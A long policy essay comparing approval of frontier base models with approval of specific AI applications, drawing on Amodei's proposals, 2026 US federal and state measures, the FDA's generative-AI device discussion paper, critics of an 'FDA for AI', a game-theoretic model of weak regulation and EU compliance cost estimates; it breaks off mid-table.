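Hinton had just taken part in a closed briefing for US senators, where someone raised the idea of making companies prove safety first. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the interview, he left slightly more optimistic but noted that the senators who attended were already more worried than most. He does not want AI development to stop. He said he was speculating, but guessed that there may be only a year or two before the situation becomes much worse.

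Amodei's proposals are more specific about what the government would test and when it could intervene. The June essay compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes requiring a qualified outside party to test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release only if the risk from any of those four dangers was unacceptable.

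In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extended the idea to models that nobody outside the company is using. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Amodei also calls for mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and rules on how fast the whole industry advances. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block both commercial releases and "internal frontier training/deployments", following a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This is close to the Training Authorization in *Certified Safe*, although Amodei has not described the stages in as much detail.

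Anthropic has begun to limit itself voluntarily. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls six weeks a substantial delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone falls behind those that do not, which is an argument for a law that applies to all of them. Amodei has a commercial interest in binding competitors to rules that Anthropic already follows, but the argument would hold for whichever company was most cautious.

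### What the US government and the states can refuse

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine powerful models early. The government gets up to 30 days of access before the developer shares a covered model with other trusted partners, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A draft that Trump refused to sign in May would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks for the review, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

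The government cannot use the results to refuse a release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, and the White House denied that it was overseeing models. By comparison, in 1938 Congress gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and in 1962 it extended this to 180 days because 60 had proved too few.

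Some observers doubt that the review is voluntary in practice. Within days of the order, OpenAI promised to take part, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that, as of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. A developer might well postpone a launch to avoid angering the government. It would then be obeying a regulator that had published no standard and issued no decision the developer could appeal. Amodei's defined process is meant to prevent this kind of power.

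The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). If an auditor finds that a company's controls are poor, the accord gives the government no legal power to stop that company's next model.

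The state laws in California, New York and Illinois are binding, but they mostly concern disclosure, and none makes a developer wait for the state's permission to release a model. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It also protects whistleblowers and requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report such incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

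| Measure | What it asks of developers | Can a government refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary early access for up to 30 days | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary safety teams and outside auditors | No |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework and incident reports | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework and faster incident reports | No |
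| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, with annual audits from 2028 | No |
| Amodei's proposal, not enacted | Risk assessments and mandatory outside testing | Yes, and it could also block training |

No government in the United States has the legal power to approve or reject base models. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Under such a law, a state could in principle introduce approval on its own. *Certified Safe* describes state-by-state approval as unlikely to work.

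### An acceptable model in a dangerous product

Suppose Amodei's proposal became law and a company built the hypothetical triage assistant on an approved model. Testers would have established that the model gives little help to weapon-makers and hackers and stays under human control, but they would not have tested it on triage. If nobody has to approve the assistant, the first good evidence that it misses heart attacks may come from patients it sent to the waiting room. Even if someone raised the problem during the model's review, the government could not refuse the release because of it, since it is not among the four dangers that allow a refusal.

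The company could also choose a smaller model, trained with less computing power than the threshold, and then no authority would examine either the model or the product. The amount of computing power used in training is a reasonable guide to whether a model might help with a biological weapon, but a poor one to how much harm a mistake will do in an emergency department.

Anderljung and colleagues accept that harm may depend almost entirely on a context that the developer cannot see. A model that writes good advertising copy can also write propaganda, and one that edits portraits for artists can also fake pictures of people without their consent. Approving products would not stop most of these abuses, because the people who commit them would not apply for approval. The triage company, however, is honest and easy to find, and it would submit its evidence if the law required it to. If regulators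 approve only the base model, they give up a check on the companies most likely to comply with it.

The central body could try to close the gap with conditions on the model. A deployment card like those *Certified Safe* describes might forbid medical use until someone had tested the model for it. But someone would then have to judge those tests for each medical product, which amounts to a second approval. The developer would also have to enforce the condition, and it often cannot see how its customers use the model.

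*Certified Safe* applies the FAA's procedure to the base model but not to the products built on it. Aviation is an awkward precedent for this, because the FAA certifies aircraft as well as engines, and an airline cannot carry passengers in an untested aircraft just because its engines are certified.

Supporters can reply that they never proposed to abolish other laws. Anderljung and colleagues want frontier regulation to complement rules for particular uses. Amodei worries more that regulators will delay AI's benefits than that they will overlook its risks in "downstream applications". But the main example is new medicines discovered with AI, which typically spend seven or eight years in the approval process. Amodei wants the FDA to accept newer kinds of evidence and move faster, and does not ask it to stop requiring approval for drugs.

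In American medicine, approval of the base model would add to the FDA's existing review, which the triage assistant would still have to pass. In fields where no authority approves products in advance, applications would still reach the market without review. For example, a company that sells landlords software for choosing tenants needs no federal approval today, and it would still need none if it built the software on an approved model, however badly the software treated applicants.

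## The case for approving only the application

A government could instead exempt base models from approval and require it only for products with particular uses. The regulator in each field would judge the finished product, whichever model its builder had chosen. A device regulator would examine the hypothetical triage assistant without anyone having to approve the model inside it. The United States already regulates medical devices this way.

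### Testing a product for a known purpose

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines where along the value chain the FDA's methods would work, and concludes that they fit the application best. It takes no position on whether to create a new agency. The paper grew out of a meeting in late 2023, where the institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss whether AI needed its own FDA.

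Once a regulator knows who will use a product and for what, it can test whether the product is safe and works. To do the same for a base model, it would have to identify in advance every harm the model might cause in any product built on it. The institute doubts that empirical testing can do this.

The argument applies to benefits as well as harms. The FDA approves products that carry risks if their benefits outweigh them, and only a product with a purpose has benefits to measure. If a triage assistant missed two heart attacks in every hundred, a regulator might accept it where nurses alone missed four, and reject it where they missed one. The regulator could not make this comparison for a base model. The AI Now Institute thinks AI policy has concentrated on safety and has rarely made companies show that their products work, which it expects some could not do.

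Defining the use also makes clear who bears the risk. The institute distinguishes an AI system's users, who buy it, from its subjects, the people they use it on. When a hospital chooses a triage assistant, its patients suffer from the assistant's mistakes. A device regulator can make sure that the tests include the patients the hospital serves.

The institute prefers regulators to act before sale, when a company has the strongest reason to cooperate because it cannot earn anything from its product until the regulator agrees. Once a product is on the market, the FDA has less power and a worse record of using it. Large technology companies can also treat fines as a cost of doing business.

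This is a good argument against certifying a base model as safe for every purpose. It is weaker against a review limited to a few known dangers, such as the four in Amodei's proposal. A government does not need a complete list of harms to find out whether a model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Approving only applications would leave that danger unexamined.

### What base-model developers would still have to do

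The AI Now Institute would still have the law require base-model developers, at a minimum, to document their models clearly, including the training data, because people evaluating applications need that information. For example, a high score by the triage company's assistant on published medical exam questions would mean little if the model had seen the answers in training. The records would also help investigators after something went wrong.

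For the models themselves, the institute suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide than the FDA, because it deals with systemic risk. The suggestion is brief, but bank supervision illustrates how it might work. The US Federal Reserve tests whether large banks have enough capital to survive a severe recession, and applies stricter rules to banks whose failure would hurt many others. It does this without trying to predict every way a bank could fail.

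An AI authority working on similar lines would find out which hospitals, banks and power companies depended on the same model. It could then assess what would happen if the model proved faulty or its developer withdrew it, and require the most exposed organisations to keep a fallback. None of this would require approval before release, but the authority would have to monitor several sectors, which a device regulator cannot do.

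### The finished device in American law

The FDA applied the same principle to generative AI in its discussion paper of 18 August 2026. The manufacturer must prove that the finished device is safe and effective, whatever model it uses. The paper states that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review.

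The FDA would evaluate the device as the manufacturer configures it for real use. For the triage assistant, that includes the instructions, the protocol, the checks on the output and the nurse's screen. Two companies could build triage assistants on the same model, and the agency could approve one and reject the other. The base-model developer would not apply for approval, though it could choose to give the agency confidential information in a master file.

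The finished-device principle is existing practice, but the paper's methods for applying it to generative AI are only ideas for comment. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence future applications should contain. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Formal rules may take years. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that important guidance came years after that.

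### Two scales of risk

The first of the paper's two risk scales measures how far each function of a device acts for itself. It has four levels:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It gives information that directs action, such as urging someone to go to an emergency department.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely on its own.

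The second scale measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics reports several of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash carries little risk, while advice on whether chest pain requires a hospital visit carries high risk, although both are only information. When software acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection poses less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

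The FDA would judge what the software does in practice. A company could not move a device down the first scale by adding "talk to your doctor" to its advice. Reviewers would also consider how a long conversation might develop, because a chatbot that begins with general information can end by telling a patient what to do. Excessive caution also counts as a harm. A triage assistant that marked every patient as urgent would never send someone having a heart attack to the waiting room, but its ratings would not help the nurse decide whom to treat first.

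The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and base-model developers, supports the two scales but says the paper gives no objective criteria for placing a device on them. Two companies could describe similar products differently. If a small difference in the description brought much heavier requirements, companies would design products to stay just below the threshold. The Chamber wants worked examples, and requirements that rise gradually with risk. It also opposes treating every product for patients as riskier than one for professionals. The FDA is considering this because patients often cannot tell when an answer is wrong.

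### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

A nurse can describe the same patient in countless ways, and a generative device may answer differently each time, so no company can test every combination. The FDA therefore suggests assessing a device's competency, an idea loosely based on how medicine trains and evaluates doctors. Examiners test new doctors on a range of skills rather than on every patient they might meet, and senior doctors then supervise their work.

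The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the finished device through many test cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, and the FDA would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk.

| Group | What testers would examine | A possible test of the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (three elements) | Recognising emergencies, staying within the task, admitting uncertainty | Whether it raises the urgency when a patient gets worse |
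| Clinical proficiency (four) | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Whether it notices an implausible blood pressure reading |
| Generalisability (two) | Consistent answers, equal performance across groups of patients | Whether rewording a note changes the urgency level |
| Agentic conduct (one) | Planning, noticing when a tool fails, waiting for human approval before irreversible steps | Relevant only if it can act, for example by ordering a blood test |

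The company would set its methods and pass marks beforehand. Whoever graded the answers, even a language model, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the base-model developer.

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in a real clinic, so the second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods, each more rigorous than the one before and generally involving patients more closely:

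1. The company runs the device on the records of past patients.
2. The device runs alongside real care, but the staff do not see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases.
5. The company carries out a prospective study, in which it follows new patients, sometimes after assigning them at random to care with or without the device.

Not every device would need the fifth. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the agency to give examples of when the second would be enough.

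Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA considers comparing the device with a median clinician or the consensus of a panel of clinicians. According to Digital Health Insights, the comparison could involve either the device alone or the clinician and device together, depending on the intended use. For the triage assistant, the useful comparison is between nurses with and without it, because nurses who trust it too readily might do worse using it, even if it scored well alone.

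The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers testing of the specific tasks a device is supposed to perform. That is closer to the AI Now Institute's reasoning, which depends on a defined use. If testers know the device's purpose, they know which patients to include and which mistakes to count. But even a narrow use allows far more inputs than anyone can test, so they can only test a sample.

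### Less certainty before sale, more checking afterwards

Because testing before sale is incomplete, the FDA asks whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if companies monitored their devices more closely afterwards. They might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for gradual changes in performance. The agency also asks whether other software could do some of this monitoring.

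Innolitics, which proposed such a trade to the FDA in 2024, argues that a pre-market study tests one version of a device on one group of patients, months before launch. A small company might go bankrupt paying for it. Monitoring continues as conditions change and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy whose clients would benefit from a lighter review, but its point about unpredicted failures is sound.

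But monitoring can also miss problems, or find them only after a patient has died. Repeating the original benchmarks will not reveal a problem that they did not test for, and reviewing a sample of cases can easily miss rare errors. If the triage assistant made a dangerous error with one patient in 2,000, clinicians who reviewed 500 randomly chosen cases would have only about a one-in-five chance of seeing it. They would also need to know what later happened to each patient, which the hospital knows but the triage company may not.

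The trade also depends on companies doing the monitoring. Healthcare Dive reported that in an earlier FDA consultation on checking AI devices in use, industry groups opposed universal requirements and patients asked for stronger reporting. If the agency relaxed its review first and the monitoring stayed weak, it would have less evidence both before and after approval. By the AI Now Institute's reasoning, it would also have given up its strongest means of making companies comply.

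### Which generative devices the FDA has let through

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that none of them is a generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, from June, also found no evidence of one.

The consultancy Innolitics disagrees, saying that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a device with a language-model function, made by UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between appointments. The disagreement may be about definitions, because Innolitics also says that the device converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol, so the model does not make the medical decisions.

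Several other products have "breakthrough" designation, which gives a company more contact with the agency and priority in review but does not allow it to sell the product. They include tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary, and RecovryAI's application for patients.

Some companies can reach patients before authorisation through a pilot called TEMPO. It covers digital devices for long-term conditions, whether or not they use generative AI, and is tied to a new payment scheme in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. A manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain rules, including the need for authorisation before sale, while it collects data on how its device performs. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, a law firm's summary, gives the limits:

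- The FDA may choose up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, or 40 altogether.
- The devices must pose no serious risk, and clinicians must supervise the treatment.
- Patients must give enhanced consent after learning that the device is part of the pilot.

Participants must later apply for authorisation, according to McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*.

Four companies had joined the FDA's TEMPO pilot by 21 August 2026. One of them, Limbic, offers an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. A clinician remains responsible for each patient. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the participating devices work for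 these uses. For these products, the government has therefore suspended the rule that a company must prove effectiveness first. The pilot may show whether monitoring can make up for the lack of prior proof, but it excludes the riskiest devices, so its results will be of little use for judging emergency triage.

### What commenters told the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, as reported by Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

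Provider groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. They argued that these companies are best placed to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their position fits the finished-device principle but leaves open what a device maker can demand from the developer of the model inside the device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to develop its evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. It also warned the agency not to let the two risk scales become a new system of device classes.

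In an earlier consultation, AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, had already said that the FDA's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its approval routes, as reported by Al-Faruque (2025) in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.

### Uses that no regulator approves

Approving only applications works in medicine because the FDA can keep a device off the market. Most fields have no authority with that power. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act against an employer that discriminates, but employers can buy software that ranks job applicants without the commission's approval. Most software for tutoring children or keeping lonely people company also reaches users without any agency's approval.

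Drugs also face a second check, as the AI Now Institute notes, because doctors can decline to prescribe them and insurers can refuse to pay for them. Hiring software has no equivalent check. The employer who buys it saves time, while a wrongly rejected applicant may never learn of the mistake. To rely on approving applications, a government would have to give existing agencies new powers or create new agencies, field by field. Until it did, many harmful products would reach the public without review.

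Even in medicine, companies can avoid FDA review by choosing a different use for their product. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now stay just outside what the agency regulates, for example by handling administrative work. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives personal wellness recommendations to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature for review.

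### General chatbots that people use for medicine

A general chatbot is a finished product, but its maker does not sell it as a medical device, so the FDA does not review it, even though people ask it medical questions. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, Carnegie Mellon researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health. Agnew added that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

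The result is inconsistent. The FDA gives advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care as an example of a high-risk function. A company that sells software to give this advice needs approval, but a person with chest pain can get similar advice from a general chatbot that no medical regulator has examined. A hospital nurse could also paste a patient's notes into the chatbot and ask how urgent the case is. If approval delays specialised products and raises their prices, some people will use the unapproved chatbot instead.

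Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers advertise them for health. The FDA could test how a chatbot answers medical questions, but the same product also gives legal advice, helps with homework and writes code. Approving it as an application would raise the same problem the AI Now Institute sees in base models, which is that nobody could list all the uses beforehand. Regulators could require the company to meet standards for health questions, but they would have to drop the rule that a product's intended use decides whether they oversee it.

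### Many reviews of the same model

If regulators approve only applications, each regulator has to examine the same base model separately. A device regulator, a bank regulator and an energy regulator might all need to understand how one model behaves when its instructions conflict. Ten companies that built devices on that model would each submit their own evaluation to the FDA.

Some of this repetition is useful because a model can behave differently under different instructions, so a good result for one device does not prove that another is safe. The FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, according to Innolitics, which would let reviewers compare devices and save each company from inventing its own tests. But ten reviewers of finished devices may still all miss the same weakness in the training data.

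If only applications need approval, a reviewer who finds a weakness in a base model has no direct way to get the model itself corrected. The FDA could refuse to approve a triage assistant that misread women's chest pain because of its base model, but the base model's developer could keep selling the model to insurers.

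## The case against pre-market approval, and who would bear its cost

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering holding back advanced AI models until they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". outofcontrol's essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies to Hassett and sets out most of the case against approval. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* also argued that waiting for officials had held back promising medicines and would hold back AI.

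By July the administration had ruled out formal licensing. "There will not be an FDA for AI," said Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Krishnan objected to an agency that would make a company hire a team of lawyers before releasing a model.

### Delay, free speech and the meaning of "proven safe"

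The essay mainly argues that delay kills people. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. According to the essay, experts estimate that delays in approving this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public blames them when a drug harms patients but rarely when people die waiting for one. A base model has uses throughout the economy, so holding it back could delay medical research, faster diagnosis and fixes for security flaws in hospital software all at once.

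The essay's death toll leaves out the people whom the FDA protected by refusing or postponing dangerous drugs such as thalidomide. The essay also compares the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. But the figure for drugs runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work and trials. A 30-day review, the maximum in the US government's voluntary scheme, would take up between 7 and 10 per cent of such a model's life. That delay matters, especially for a model that defenders need against hackers, but it is far smaller than the comparison with drugs suggests.

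The essay then raises the questions of what "safe" means, who defines it and how long proving it would take. It argues that any evaluation should count the benefits lost through delay as well as the harm avoided. The FDA already does this for medical devices, but a base model has no defined use for which to compare benefit and harm, so the objection is stronger for base models than for an application such as a triage assistant.

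Another objection is that pre-market approval may violate free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops people from speaking instead of penalising them afterwards. The essay argues that the First Amendment gives AI models some protection because they produce and convey information. It concludes that requiring approval for them looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint, but it cites no court ruling on an AI model. The argument seems stronger for a general chatbot, which might write a political speech, than for software that sorts emergency patients.

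This is an objection of principle, because if the courts accepted it, even a quick, cheap and accurate review would be unlawful. Delay is mostly a design problem, which a government could reduce by setting a deadline for decisions, exempting weaker models or letting defenders use a model while the review continued.

### What opponents would do instead

The essay favours voluntary testing, technical standards, shared information and a rapid response to specific threats. It also calls it reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders powerful new tools early. This is a concession, because defenders get a head start only if everyone else waits.

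Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory organisation. FINRA is the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. A similar body for AI might recruit experts more easily than a government agency, but the companies it judged would strongly influence it.

Even without a formal approval requirement, companies may not be free to release what they like. According to PYMNTS, Krishnan spoke weeks after the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

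Supporters of approval argue that early rules can prevent harsher ones later. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* contrasts nuclear power with biology, where scientists and regulators agreed on limits as the field advanced. It argues that after accidents such as Chernobyl, nuclear regulators became so strict that they held back an energy source much safer than oil. Two examples cannot establish a rule, but they show that an industry without early regulation may not end up freer in the long run.

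### The conditions that make drug approval work

Drug approval combines compulsory testing with the power to refuse a product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain why each depends on the other. A company follows the FDA's rules for trials because it cannot sell the drug without the results. It also tests more than it otherwise would, because the agency usually demands stronger evidence than the company itself would need. A voluntary scheme gives the company neither incentive.

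The two Harvard researchers ask which conditions make pre-market approval workable and whether frontier AI meets them. They take no position on whether approval is the best policy for drugs.

| Condition | Drugs and medical devices | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined thing to approve | A particular molecule or device | Fine-tuning and added software can change the risks, so it is unclear what counts as a new model |
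| Companies that the regulator can identify | Known applicants, with staff who deal with regulators | A few known developers, but many companies that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, measured in large samples | Some harms that nobody has yet imagined, with no established warning signs of a catastrophe |
| Tests that the regulator can observe | Registered trials involving outside scientists | Incomplete records, which companies hesitate to share |
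| Development that the regulator can detect | Doctors and insurers make secret sales difficult | Small or foreign laboratories might escape notice |
| Supporting institutions | Medical professions, insurers and courts | Similar institutions at an early stage |

Most of these gaps are design problems. Lawmakers could define which changes create a new model, and require developers to keep records and give inspectors access to them. Regulators could detect large training runs through the companies that supply the computing power. Frontier developers, like drug companies, also depend on a steady supply of new products, so they have a reason not to mislead a regulator whose approval they will need again.

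The uncertainty about harm is closer to an objection in principle. A drug trial can estimate how often a known injury occurs because thousands of patients take the same substance. A catastrophe caused by AI may never have happened before, so there is no sample for estimating its probability. Carpenter and Ezell consider this difference perhaps the greatest obstacle to pre-market approval, along with the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and release. They compare the problem to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

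They leave open the possibility of approval. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale, and compulsory review came decades later, after advances in pharmacology and statistics. Reporting rules and incident records could similarly prepare the way for AI approval. But they warn that learning gradually is dangerous if the first serious failure is also the worst one.

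Even the FDA struggles to enforce its requirements once a product is on sale. Companies made 85 commitments to carry out further studies of drugs approved in 2008, but had fulfilled only 26 by 2013, according to research the paper cites. This record is a reason for caution about the proposal to accept less evidence about generative devices before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

Opponents and supporters may also disagree about how concentrated the industry should be. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may be easier when a few large companies dominate, because the regulator can watch them all. Opponents count that dominance among the harms approval would cause.

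### How a weak rule for builders can lower safety

Requiring approval only for applications could also change how much base-model developers spend on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this possibility with a mathematical game between a developer and an application builder, in which a regulator sets the rules before the game starts.

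The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the builder's product, both or neither.
2. The developer and the builder agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make the model, or drops out.
4. The builder decides how much safety to add, or drops out.
5. They sell the product and share the revenue. If either has dropped out, both get nothing.

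In the simplest version, safety is a single number and safer products bring in more revenue. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling its contribution costs four times as much. Suppose that revenue equals the final level of safety and the companies split it equally. If the developer brings safety to *d* and the builder raises it to *s*, their profits are:

- Developer: ½*s* − *d*²
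- Builder: ½*s* − (*s* − *d*)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until the cost of a little more equals its half of the extra revenue. Each contributes 0.25, so the finished product's safety level is 0.50. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the builder's product to reach 0.40, a level it already exceeds. The developer can now contribute nothing and rely on the law to make the builder do the work. On its own, the builder would stop at 0.25, but it must reach 0.40 to sell anything. That costs it 0.16 out of revenue of 0.20, so it makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer receives 0.20 for no effort, more than the 0.1875 it received before. The rule has reduced the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40.

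The same formulas give the results of other rules:

| Rule | Developer adds | Builder adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Model must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Model must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

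Under the last rule, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. A promise alone could not have achieved this, because once the developer had invested, the builder would have saved money by doing less than it had agreed. The law makes each company's promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

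They prove that in this simple version, whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue, some weak rule for builders will lower safety. The proof does not establish how large the drop is, and in their worked example safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. With an equal split, minimums between 0.375 and 0.50 lower safety by up to a quarter, and those below 0.375 have no effect. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety, but it can take away all the builder's profit. At exactly 0.50, for example, the builder spends its entire share of the revenue on compliance while the developer spends nothing.

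The result assumes that buyers notice safety and pay for it, that the regulator can measure and enforce it, and that the builder can supply whatever safety the developer leaves out. A triage company can add checks to the model's output, but it cannot filter the data the developer used to train the model. If the developer cut its efforts too far, the company might be unable to meet the minimum however much it spent, and the developer would lose a customer. The game also leaves out lawsuits and damage to the developer's reputation, either of which could keep the developer investing in safety.

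No data from real companies support the result, so it cannot show how often such a drop would happen, but it identifies a danger in lenient approval of applications. If a regulator requires less safety than hospitals already obtain, the developer may leave more of the safety work to the builder. The FDA's usual requirement for clinical evidence is less likely to have this effect, as long as it is stricter than what the market would require.

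### What compliance costs

The available estimates for Europe date from 2021, when the EU was still debating its AI Act. They cover the cost of meeting the proposed rules, and approval itself could cost more or less. According to DataGuidance, a study for the European Commission put the average cost at about €30,000 a year for each AI product, or roughly 17 per cent of the investment in it, which implies an average investment of about €176,000.

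The proposal required providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. A company without one would pay much more. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, estimated that setting one up would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. The first year would therefore cost up to about €400,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used that figure for a small business with one high-risk product.

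CEPS replied that a company pays the full amount only if it does not already have a quality system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reported that the Commission's assessment left the cost out because its staff believed most companies making AI systems already had one. Both sides may be right about different companies. An established maker of medical devices already has a quality system and can use it for a triage assistant, while a new software company would have to build one before its first sale. If one system served five products at no extra cost, the first-year cost would fall to between €53,000 and €80,000 per product.

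The total cost to the economy depends on how many products count as high-risk. The European Commission assumed that 10 per cent would. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, disputed this in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), arguing that the law's definition was expansive. In 2025 the Commission also warned that missing technical standards and delays in appointing assessment bodies could significantly increase companies' costs.

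In the 2025 financial year, the US FDA charged device companies about $540,000 to review an application for Premarket Approval and about $24,000 for a 510(k), with lower rates for small businesses. The fee is often less than the cost of the experiments that a company must carry out before the agency decides, which Carpenter and Ezell identify as the main cost of approval.

### Sharing the cost of one model approval

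Requiring approval for both a base model and the products built on it need not double the cost, because many products can share the model's approval. As an invented example, suppose that approving an application costs €300,000, of which €100,000 goes on questions about the model inside it. If a central approval answered those questions once, for €10 million, each later application would cost €200,000 to approve, plus a share of the €10 million that shrinks as more products use the model.

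| Products needing approval | Each product's share of the model approval | Application approval | Total per product |
|---|---|---|---|
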